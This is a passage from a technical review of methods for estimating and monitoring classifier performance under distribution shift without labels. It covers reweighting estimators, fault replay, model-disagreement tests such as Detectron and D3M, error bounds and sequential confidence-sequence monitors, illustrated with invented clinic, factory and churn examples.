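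Accuracy is often the wrong thing to estimate. At the invented clinic, a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of the women. Yet established methods mainly estimate accuracy, as Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) note in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. Li and colleagues extended their method to other metrics, but their best combination of estimators was off by 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct), compared with 3.1 for accuracy. A precision estimate that is typically off by 24 points is of little use to an operator who cares about needless recalls.

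Li and colleagues designed the method for changes of scanner, protocol or site, and assume that the population and the meaning of the labels stay the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample to check the estimate and, if necessary, correct it.

### When labels and features shift together

Real shifts often fit neither label shift nor covariate shift. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, the share who leave rises in some states and falls in others, but among customers in the same state with the same outcome, the other features are distributed as before. Chen and colleagues call this sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features may change together while the distribution of the remaining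 features, given the label and those few, stays the same.

Suppose two states are the same size, and the reference data in each match the earlier example, where x is 0 or 1. In deployment, x is 1 for 76% of inputs in the first state and 34% in the second. The overall share is still 55%, so a test on x alone would detect no change. Applying the label-shift calculation within each state gives estimated error rates of 12% in the first and 18% in the second. Assuming covariate shift instead would give 16.5% and 13.5%, making the first state's error rate the higher one.

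Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled inputs are enough to identify such a shift if the unshifted features differ sufficiently between labels. This condition fails when too many features shift, because too little stays fixed to determine the new label frequencies. Their method, SEES, searches for weights that make the reference inputs match the deployment inputs and depend only on the label and a few features. It then applies these weights to the model's errors. In their 2022 tests on natural shifts, SEES reduced the estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

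SEES did less well in a newer comparison. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tabular data against the paper's own method, EPA. EPA sorts each feature and the model's output into ten bins. It then weights the examples so that each bin has the same share as in deployment, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible so that a few examples don't dominate the estimate.

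The table gives the average estimation error, in percentage points, for some of the most harmful shifts tested. The natural shifts are between US states and between years in census data. The model's error here is the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label.

| | Covariate shift, error up 11–21 points | Joint shift, error up 27–34 points | Natural shift, error up 24–34 points |
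|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 0.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| SEES, continuous features | 1.7 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| SEES, discrete features | 4.4 | 23.5 | 16.3 |
| Domain classifier | 2.6 | 24.9 | 16.7 |
| Matching feature means | 11.1 | 31.0 | not tested |

Under joint shift, every method except EPA missed most of the rise in error, including SEES, which was built for that case. Even when a shift is provably identifiable from the data, a limited sample may not give a good estimate.

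Matching only the means did worst because it misses changes like shift B, which leaves the mean of x1 the same. All the weights therefore stay equal, and the estimated error rate stays at 7.7%. Matching the shares in ten bins of x1 gives 13.6%, which is almost exactly right.

EPA also raised fewer false alarms. Under covariate shift, EPA and the domain classifier each detected about 76% of the shifts that increased the error, but EPA wrongly flagged 5.6% of the other shifts, compared with 17.1% for the domain classifier.

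Despite these results, EPA can still fail under some joint shifts. Its weights depend only on the inputs, so in the example with one binary input it would estimate 16.5% even if the true error rate were 12%. Its guarantee includes the term λ from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which is small only if a single model does well on both the reweighted reference data and the deployment data. EPA probably works better when the features nearly determine the label, because P(Y|X) then has less room to change.

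No estimator is best in every case. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) introduces another estimator, PAPE, for two-class models on tabular data. In a talk on the method, Kivimäki (2025) reported that it gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUC across more than 900 combinations of dataset and model from US census data. It has no guarantee under concept shift or for inputs outside the range of the reference data, and Amoukou and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on synthetic data in which plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

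### Why the cause of a shift matters

Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 subscribers there have no recorded activity, and that half of those 200 leave, along with 5% of the other 800. A model that predicts that everyone without recorded activity will leave is wrong about 140 people, or 14%, because 100 of the people it flags stay and 40 of the people it doesn't flag leave. Recorded activity then drops to zero for another 400 subscribers.

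- **If they have stopped listening** and are now as likely to leave as other inactive subscribers, the model is wrong about half of the 600 people it flags and 5% of the rest. Its error rate is 32%.
- **If a faulty join has filled in the zeros** and they are still listening, only 5% of them will leave. The model needlessly flags 480 people and misses 20, so its error rate is 50%.

Importance weighting gives 32% in both cases, because it assumes that people without recorded activity leave as often as they did before. Optimal transport gives 50% in both. It pairs the deployment inputs with labelled reference examples to minimize the total distance between partners, then gives each deployment input its partner's label. 400 of the newly recorded zeros are paired with people who were active, only 5% of whom left. The method therefore assumes that the shift has changed the recorded features but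 not the outcomes.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) combines transported labels with Shapley values to show which features account for the estimated change in performance. The explanation is reliable only to the extent that the assumption behind the transported labels holds, and the paper acknowledges that estimating performance without labels requires assumptions of this kind.

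Leest and colleagues tried both methods on a public dataset from a streaming service. They simulated the change in behaviour by including more users with lower activity, and the failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the users. The table shows how far each estimate of F1 was from the true value, on average over 30 draws. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
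|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well on the kind of change it assumes, but did worse than no estimate on the other kind. When both changes occurred together, the operator would have done better to keep using the old F1 score. An operator therefore needs to know why the inputs changed before trusting either estimate, and won't learn this by measuring the inputs more precisely.

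### Replaying a known fault

The pipeline that prepares the data often can. Its logs may record whether a join succeeded for each user, when a table was last refreshed, or which version of the code produced a feature. Leest and colleagues use such records to reproduce a fault on labelled reference data:

1. Measure how often the fault occurs in deployment, such as the share of users whose join fails.
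2. Introduce the fault at the same rate in the reference data, and fill in the missing values as the real pipeline does.
3. Reweight the reference examples to match the current users, using only features that the fault hasn't affected.
4. Run the model on the altered examples and compare its outputs with the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
5. Repeat the test with the fault removed but the same weights. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing it.

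In the invented case, half of all joins fail, which wipes the records of 400 active subscribers and makes no difference to 100 inactive ones. Replaying this fault on the reference data gives an error rate of 50%. Removing it gives 14%, so the estimated gain from the repair is 36 percentage points.

On the churn data with simulated missing values, combining the replay with reweighting gave F1 estimates that were off by an average of 6.8 points (with F1 now on a scale of 100). Importance weighting alone was off by 9.9, assuming no change by 11.2 and optimal transport by 15.7. Across twelve other tabular tasks, the combined estimate was off by 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting. An average error of 6.8 points is still too large for an operator who can tolerate only 2 or 3.

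The estimates of the gain from a repair were more accurate. For missing values in the churn data, they were off by 1.6 points on average, or by 2.4 points when the researchers replayed the fault without reweighting the users.

Simulation can also help with images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares the effects of simulated and real scanner changes on chest X-ray classifiers. The simulated and real changes in performance correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional image alteration, a change in sharpness. Their rankings agreed less closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.49 (identical rankings would give 1). The method therefore seems better at separating large drops from small ones than at ranking similar ones. Demographic shifts had smaller and more variable effects, which were harder to predict.

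Leest and colleagues also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring the churn model, with five faults that developed over time. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles was failing for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. The largest gain, both estimated and actual, came from correcting a faulty mapping of payment methods. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the units of some monetary features. Without reweighting, the replay's estimate of the gain from this repair would have been slightly negative. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date table of listening activity would have lowered F1, because the model would have missed more of the users who left.

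These tests favour the method, since the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the operator had identified them. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as fewer of the faults were known. Replay also can't reproduce a change that doesn't show up in the logs or the unaffected features. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate didn't show the drop. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and the labels that would have shown this take 37 days to arrive.

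## Testing whether equally good models disagree

Until labels arrive, an operator can check how far the reference data determine the model's answers on new inputs. Many models may fit the reference data equally well. It doesn't matter which one the operator deployed if they all give the same answers on the new inputs, but if their answers differ, the reference data do not determine which is right.

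In an invented example, a factory inspects metal parts. In its reference data, half of the parts are both scratched and dented, and all of these are defective. The other half have neither mark and are sound. The deployed model f flags every scratched part and makes no errors, but a model g that flags every dented part would do equally well. After a change of supplier, 35% of parts have both marks, 35% have neither, and 30% are scratched but not dented. The two models now disagree on that 30%. The error rate of f is 30% if all of those parts are sound and zero if all of them are defective.

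Disagreement between f and g can be evidence of a shift even in very small batches. The share of scratched parts has risen only from 50% to 65%, which a test on that feature could not reliably detect from ten parts. But f and g agree on every reference part, while they disagree on at least one part in 97% of batches of ten new parts.

### Detectron

The factory's operator has only f, so someone has to find a model like g. Ginsberg and colleagues do this with a test called Detectron:

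1. Start with a copy of f and train it further, both to predict the reference labels and to contradict f on the new batch.
2. Stop if its accuracy on held-out reference data falls by more than 5 percentage points.
3. Set aside the inputs on which it contradicts f, and train another model to contradict f on the rest. Continue for up to five models.
4. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one of these models contradicts f.

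With two classes, disagreeing with f means learning the opposite label. With more classes, Detectron uses a disagreement loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over every class except the one f predicted. Suppose f predicts "cat" and the other classes are "dog" and "fox". A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a loss of 2.30. If it gives "cat" 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, the loss falls to 0.80. Ginsberg and colleagues also considered maximizing the usual loss for "cat", but that loss has no upper limit and maximizing it makes training unstable.

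The reference labels must take priority, because otherwise the new model would be a bad one. Each new input therefore gets a weight of 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. If the model scores 1 point for each reference example it gets right and 1/(|Q| + 1) for each new input on which it contradicts f, then contradicting f on the whole batch always earns less than the 1 point lost by getting one more reference example wrong. With ten new inputs, for example, it earns 10/11 of a point. The real loss uses logarithms instead of points, so this argument is only approximate and the accuracy check in step 2 is still necessary.

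A flexible network trained for long enough can learn to disagree with f on almost any ten inputs, shifted or not. Detectron therefore runs the same procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference inputs, and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates on those batches. A variant averages the class probabilities of f and the other models for each input, then uses a KS test to check whether the entropy of these averages, a measure of uncertainty, has changed.

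### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and several rounds of training for every new batch. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patients' records for this purpose, and a small device may lack the computing power. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which does the heavy computation before deployment.

In D3M, the last layer of the network is Bayesian. It gives each input a normal distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score. Random draws from these distributions produce alternative sets of predictions, which take the place of Detectron's retrained models. Monitoring then works as follows:

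1. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch.
2. For each set, calculate the share of inputs on which it differs from the model's ordinary answers. The largest share is the maximum disagreement rate.
3. Before deployment, repeat this for 1,000 batches of reference inputs and store the rates.
4. In use, raise an alarm if the rate for a new batch reaches a high percentile of the stored rates, such as the 90th.

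The device needs only the model and the stored rates, with no training data and no retraining.

Because only the last layer varies, most of the draws gave the same answers as the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added randomness by drawing each predicted label from the class probabilities instead of taking the most probable label. Some of what D3M counts as disagreement is therefore ordinary uncertainty, which makes D3M partly a test of the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 50 inputs, and its score distributions have no spread, so there is only one model. Randomly drawn labels will still differ from its predictions on 5 inputs on average, and the highest count in 5,000 draws is typically 14, or 28%. If its confidence falls to 80%, the typical maximum rises to 42%.

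It also can't use information that the earlier layers discard. If the factory's network has learned to register only scratches, no draw from its last layer will respond to dents. Detectron could detect the change in supplier because it can retrain the whole network.

### Results on harmful and benign shifts

The table compares the two methods on three harmful shifts. In the first, a heart disease model moves from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. In the second, an image classifier moves from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes. In the third, which uses Camelyon17, a model for images of lymph-node tissue moves to images from a different hospital. The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected, first for batches of 10 inputs and then for batches of 50.

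| | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Detectron's base model | AUC 0.88 to 0.70 | Accuracy 87% to 77% | Accuracy 93% to 81% |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45%, 100% | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% |
| Best earlier method | 15%, 98% | 33%, 74% | 42%, 89% |
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |

Detectron's advantage over earlier methods is largest with ten inputs. On the tissue images, it detected 97% of the shifted batches, while the best earlier method, a version of MMD, detected 42%. With 50 heart patients, a simple domain classifier did almost as well as Detectron's best version.

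The D3M figures are not directly comparable with the others. D3M ran at a 10% significance level, while Ginsberg and colleagues reported the other figures at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also kept only the runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out reference data, and chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the known shifts. Before deployment, an operator could filter runs by false-alarm rate but could not choose settings using shifts that had not yet happened. With 20 heart patients, D3M detected 25% of the shifted batches on average, but results varied widely over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With 200 inputs, it detected at least 99% on all three datasets.

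None of these three tests shows whether a method ignores benign shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example of a benign shift, but their detection results cover only harmful ones. In the example, they trained a network on digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees, and its accuracy was almost the same anywhere between −5 and 85 degrees.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on both benign and harmful shifts, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. In the benign case, they trained it on patients admitted before 2018 and followed it in half-year steps to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In the harmful case, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, whose death rate was 0.8%, and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was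 7.8%. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change, but so did every other method. The benign result is encouraging, but a method that responds only to large shifts would have done equally well in both cases, so a large benign shift would have been a harder test.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues tested a related method, CALD, on 14 datasets with harmful and benign shifts. A PFN is a network that takes a labelled table as part of its input and predicts labels for new rows without any training on that table. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict a set of labelled reference rows correctly while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the reference rows, these aims conflict, and the loss on the reference rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the aims barely conflict, and the loss falls further.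 CALD therefore raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on the harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on the benign ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that a disagreement test can ignore some benign shifts. But Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the learning rates for this comparison, so their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover these results. Their theorem on why the loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. But the conflict between the two aims weakened under shift on nine of the ten, as the theory predicts.

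### From disagreement to harm and back

The argument is sound in one direction under fairly strong assumptions: each input has one right label, the labelling rule has not changed, and the class of models includes this rule. If f makes more errors after the shift, it disagrees more often with the labelling rule, which fits the reference data perfectly. So at least one model that fits the reference data as well as f does must disagree with f more often than before.

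Disagreement between the models does not imply that f is wrong. If the factory's scratched parts are all defective, f makes no errors, but g still contradicts it on 30% of the parts. Ginsberg and colleagues partly settle this by defining a covariate shift as harmful if models with a low reference loss disagree more often on the new inputs than on the reference inputs. The factory's shift therefore counts as harmful even if f is never wrong. They warn that an alarm could lead people to withhold a useful model from a new population, which would then receive worse care.

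In some real data, models are more likely to be wrong on contested inputs. As Ginsberg and colleagues added more models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and set aside the contested images, accuracy on the remaining images rose. A disagreement test can therefore help an operator decide what to label. In the factory, inspecting 20 contested parts would show whether f handles them correctly, while a random sample of 20 parts would include only about six contested ones.

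Nguyen and colleagues try to prove for D3M that disagreement implies harm. Their proof assumes two classes and an unchanged labelling rule. It also requires the disagreement between f and another model to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the input distributions and ε is a small error rate. This condition can never hold once the inputs have shifted, because the two models disagree on one fixed set of inputs, whose probability can rise by at most κ.

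D3M's other guarantees apply to an idealized version that searches all models with a low enough reference error. If a shift makes none of these models disagree with f more often than before, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. This bound does not cover the benign version of the factory's shift, because g disagrees with f more often after that shift.

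The idealized version can also miss disagreement because it compares only the largest disagreement rates. One model may disagree with f more often after the shift, but another may have disagreed with it even more often on the reference data. The maximum then doesn't rise, and D3M detects the shift about as often as it raises false alarms. This is less likely when f is more accurate. If f and another model each err on at most 10% of the reference inputs, they can disagree on up to 20% of them. If each errs on at most 1%, they can disagree on up to 2%. Nguyen and colleagues report noisy results and sensitivity to the method's settings as the main practical limits.

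Harm can also occur without any disagreement:

- **The labels are noisy.** Shift B from the earlier example raises the error rate, but f is already the best possible rule, so any model that fits as well must agree with it. D3M might still detect this shift, since it also responds to lower confidence.
- **The models share a blind spot.** Suppose cracked parts arrive at the factory, and no model in the class can register cracks. All of them would make the same mistakes. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with a curved boundary between two classes. Straight-line models that fit the reference data all agree on the shifted points, even where they may be wrong. Overly flexible models disagree even on points close to the reference data.
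- **The labelling rule changes.** If the factory starts to accept parts with both marks, f and g will agree in rejecting them and both will be wrong.

### Bounding the error

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on f's error rate. Rather than testing whether disagreement is unusual, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, ask how much worse f would look if another model were right. For a model h, called the critic, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

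Δ(f, h) = (share of deployment inputs on which f and h disagree) − (share of reference inputs on which they disagree)

If h were the true labelling rule, each disagreement would be an error, and Δ would be exactly the rise in f's error rate. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to make Δ as large as possible. They assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

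R_Q(f) ≤ (error on the reference sample) + (critic's Δ) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)]

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of reference and deployment inputs. The last term allows for sampling error. In the factory, with 1,000 parts from each period and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0 + 30% + 10.7%, or about 41%. It holds whether f is wrong on all of the contested parts or none of them. With 10,000 parts from each period, it would be 33%.

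Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that no bound is possible without assumptions, as the impossibility result for estimating error without labels also implies. They defend their own assumptions by arguing that the critic is trained to disagree with f, whereas nobody chooses the true rule to make f look bad. If even the critic rarely disagrees with f, then f is probably still accurate.

The bound depends on which critics are available. The table applies it to the three shifts from the earlier example, with unlimited data.

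| | True error rate | Bound, critics that use only x1 | Bound, any straight-line critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift A | 7.7% | 7.7% | 43% |
| Shift B | 13.7% | 24% | 24% |
| Shift C | 15.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

For shift B, the 24% bound is much tighter than the 61% from Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which has to hold for every model in the class. For the harmless shift A, a critic can tilt its boundary to mostly agree with f on the reference data but disagree with it on almost half of the deployment inputs. Under shift C, the inputs stay the same, so every critic's Δ is zero and the bound fails.

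On 11 image datasets, Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with methods that estimate the error rate, including ATC. The table covers the training methods for which they expected their assumption to hold.

| | Average distance from the true error | True error at or below the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% of cases |
| Bound, critic uses the network's features | 28.1 points | 100% |
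| Bound, critic uses only the class scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC was closer on average but usually too optimistic. The bound based on all the features was never too low, but it was 28 points too high on average. Some of that gap comes from the allowance for sampling error, and much of the rest from disagreement about inputs that f classified correctly.

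The bound based on class scores held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make reference and deployment inputs look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure. If the network's features barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, a critic that uses those features can't agree with f on one set and disagree on the other, even when f is wrong.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound. Where reference and deployment inputs overlap, Rosenfeld and Garg's critic has to agree and disagree with f on similar inputs, and it often disagrees more than necessary. Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier to find deployment inputs that resemble reference inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on them. Their bounds were tighter on several real datasets and remained reliable. However, they assume that f's errors in the overlap are no more common in deployment than in the reference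 data. Shift B breaks this assumption because it moves inputs towards a familiar region where f often errs. A more general version of their bound allows the labelling rule to change, but one of its terms requires deployment labels.

A bound can also be too low because training did not find the worst-case critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this can happen with both Detectron's loss and Rosenfeld and Garg's when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. For example, with five classes, the critic should disagree with f on an input that is twice as common in deployment as in the reference data, after weighting. But Detectron's loss spreads the disagreement evenly over the other four classes, so the critic gives f's answer a probability of 33% and each of the others about 17%, which leaves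 f's answer as its most probable one.

Marchant and colleagues replace the loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of f's answer. The critic can then put the remaining 67% on a single other class. On the heart disease data, with five levels of severity and ten patients per batch, the new loss raised Detectron's AUC for detecting the shift from 0.82 to 0.91. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. But when δ was small, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than δ allows.

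A bound that is typically 15 points too high will rarely show that a shift is benign for an operator with a tolerance of 2 or 3 points. The bound is more useful when the tolerance is a fixed limit well above the current error rate. If f errs on 5% of reference inputs and the limit is 30%, a bound of 20% would be a reason to keep the model running until labels arrive, provided the labelling rule has not changed.

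## Monitoring over time with few or no labels

Labels usually arrive a few at a time, so an operator can check the model's error rate after every batch. With an ordinary significance test, each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm. Suppose that each week the clinic pools all its labels so far and tests at the 0.05 level whether the error rate has changed. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one check, 14% after five, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

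Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem in a simulation. They computed a standard lower bound on an average, which should exceed the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it after every new observation, the chance that it had exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10%.

One remedy is to make each test stricter, so that the levels of all the tests add up to 0.05. This makes the tests stricter than they need to be, because successive tests share most of their data and the correction ignores the overlap. If the operator halves the level at every check, the twentieth check has a level of only 0.00000005, and the margin of error never shrinks, however much data comes in. If the level falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for check number i, the margin does shrink, but in the simulations it stayed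 wider than the margin of a method designed for repeated checks.

### A bound that holds at every check

The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of lower bounds L_1, L_2, ..., one for each new label. The probability that at least one bound in the series is wrong is δ, whereas an ordinary bound has that probability of being wrong at each check. The guarantee therefore still holds if the operator checks every day, stops at any point or decides to collect more labels.

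One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim, as Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and after t labels has

M_t = [1 + λ(z_1 − 0.1)] × [1 + λ(z_2 − 0.1)] × … × [1 + λ(z_t − 0.1)]

Here z is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 2, each error multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair.

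Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying the money by 1/δ in a fair or losing game to at most δ. If the claim is true, the gambler therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40 units. If the true error rate is 30%, the gambler needs only about 24 labels to reach 40 units. To get a lower bound on the error rate, the software runs a separate game against every possible rate and takes the lowest rate whose game has not yet reached 40 units.

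### The monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts:

1. Compute an upper bound U on the reference risk from the labelled reference data.
2. Whenever deployment labels arrive, update the lower bound L_t on the deployment risk.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t is greater than U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

If both bounds are correct, L_t can exceed U + ε only when the deployment risk is more than ε above the reference risk. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever kind of shift occurs.

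The operator pays for this guarantee with a margin on each side. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled reference examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, gives a margin of

√[ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 1,000)] = 0.043

The upper bound on the reference error rate is then 14.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the running lower bound exceeds 19.3%. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses are tighter. In a simulation with 1,000 reference examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas got a margin of about 2.5 points, which would lower the alarm threshold here to 17.5%.

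The table shows roughly how many deployment labels the monitor would need if the shift were present from the start. These numbers are for a lower bound tuned in advance to the size of the shift, so real delays would be longer.

| True deployment error rate | Hoeffding bounds, alarm line 19.3% | Variance-adaptive bounds, alarm line 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | no reliable detection | 43,000 |
| 20% | 37,000 | 1,800 |
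| 25% | 570 | 210 |
| 30% | 160 | 80 |
| 40% | 43 | 26 |

A clinic that labels 100 cases a week would take nearly six weeks to detect a rise to 25% with the looser bounds, and about two weeks with the tighter ones. A rise to 18% is also harmful at this tolerance, but the Hoeffding monitor would probably never detect it. More reference labels would help, since 10,000 would reduce the Hoeffding margin to 1.4 points.

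Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others across the image. Only the moved digits consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, even though they look the least damaged to a person. But Kozyra and Reinert's network hardly lost any accuracy on moved digits, so measuring the errors is safer than relying on what convolutional networks usually tolerate.

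Conformal test martingales, the comparison method, use similar betting to test for any departure from a constant distribution. Even with a score based on the model's errors, they behaved much the same under slow benign drift as under slow harmful drift. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the start, because they compare the data only with earlier data from the same stream.

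### Averages that hide a recent failure

When the error rate changes over time, this monitor tracks the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. A long period of good performance can therefore hide a recent failure. Suppose the clinic's model has an error rate of 10% over its first 5,000 labels, about a year's worth, and the rate then jumps to 40%. After the jump, the running risk takes 1,000 labels to pass 15%, the limit set by the tolerance, and about 2,250 to pass the alarm line of 19.3%. Collecting those 2,250 labels takes more than five months, even before adding the margin on the deployment side. If the model had failed from the first day, 43 labels could have been enough to raise the alarm.

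The running risk ignores brief lapses, which may suit an operator for whom an alarm means an expensive retraining. But for a model that makes medical decisions, five months is too long to wait.

Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk has exceeded a fixed limit at any single time. Correct predictions from before the risk rose can still delay detection. In the betting example, 100 labels at an error rate of 5% would shrink the gambler's money to about a ten-millionth of a unit. If the error rate then rose to 30%, it would take about 130 labels, instead of 24, for the money to reach 40 units.

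They reduce this delay by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit. They can also reduce it by using only the most recent observations in the calculation. Using fewer observations detects changes faster but makes false alarms more likely. On satellite images in which land use changed over the years, their method was the fastest of those with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the plain running average with the limit was faster, but it raised some alarms too early.

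Another solution is to compare old and new data directly. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compute one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. If the risk has risen, the backward sequence settles on the new value while the forward one still reflects the old. The method raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. With only a forward sequence, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change, but with both it stops growing.

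In exchange, the operator accepts occasional false alarms. The average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least about 1/(2α) observations, where α is the failure probability of each sequence. With α = 0.001, that is about 500 observations, or five weeks at the clinic. A simpler compromise is to restart the original monitor every quarter. If each run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance over a year is at most 20%, and no more than three months of earlier good results can delay the detection of a failure.

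### Replacing the labels with predicted errors

All of these monitors need deployment labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace them with the output of a second model, which predicts how large the first model's error will be on each input:

1. Train the error predictor on labelled data.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold that separates large true errors from small ones, and a threshold on the predicted errors that picks out as many of the large ones as possible. At most 20% of the inputs it picks out may have small errors.
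3. In deployment, count how many inputs have a predicted error above the threshold, and compute a running lower bound on their share.
4. Subtract the share of wrongly flagged inputs found in the reference data, and raise an alarm if the result is too high.

They count inputs above a threshold because their error predictors estimated the size of errors poorly. On four tabular datasets, the predictors explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors. The predictors still ranked inputs well enough to find 40% to 90% of the large errors.

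The guarantee on false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged inputs make up, on average, no larger a share of all inputs in deployment than in the reference data. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the reference inputs. The predictor flags 8% of the reference inputs, and the model is right on one-fifth of those, so 1.6% of the reference inputs are wrongly flagged. If the predictor flags 20% of the inputs in deployment, subtracting 1.6% suggests that the model is wrong on at least 18.4% of deployment inputs.

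But if the flagged inputs are of the same kind as before, the model is still right on a fifth of them, so 4% of all inputs are now wrongly flagged and the correct figure is 16%. The assumption therefore fails when the flagged group grows but its composition stays the same, which is an ordinary case. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, though the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. Like other methods that don't use deployment labels, the monitor also can't detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

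The alarm has two versions. The stricter one compares the estimated share of large errors found by the predictor with the share of all large errors in the reference data (10% in this example). The other compares it only with the share that the predictor found in that data (6.4%). The second version detects far more shifts, and the main experiments use it. But it can raise an alarm when the model makes no more errors than before and the predictor merely finds more of them.

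On simulated shifts in the four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors instead of counting them detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm using the true errors, with no tolerance.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states, then applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after the shift began. Only 2% of its alarms were false, so an alarm would be good evidence of harm, but an operator could conclude little from the absence of one.

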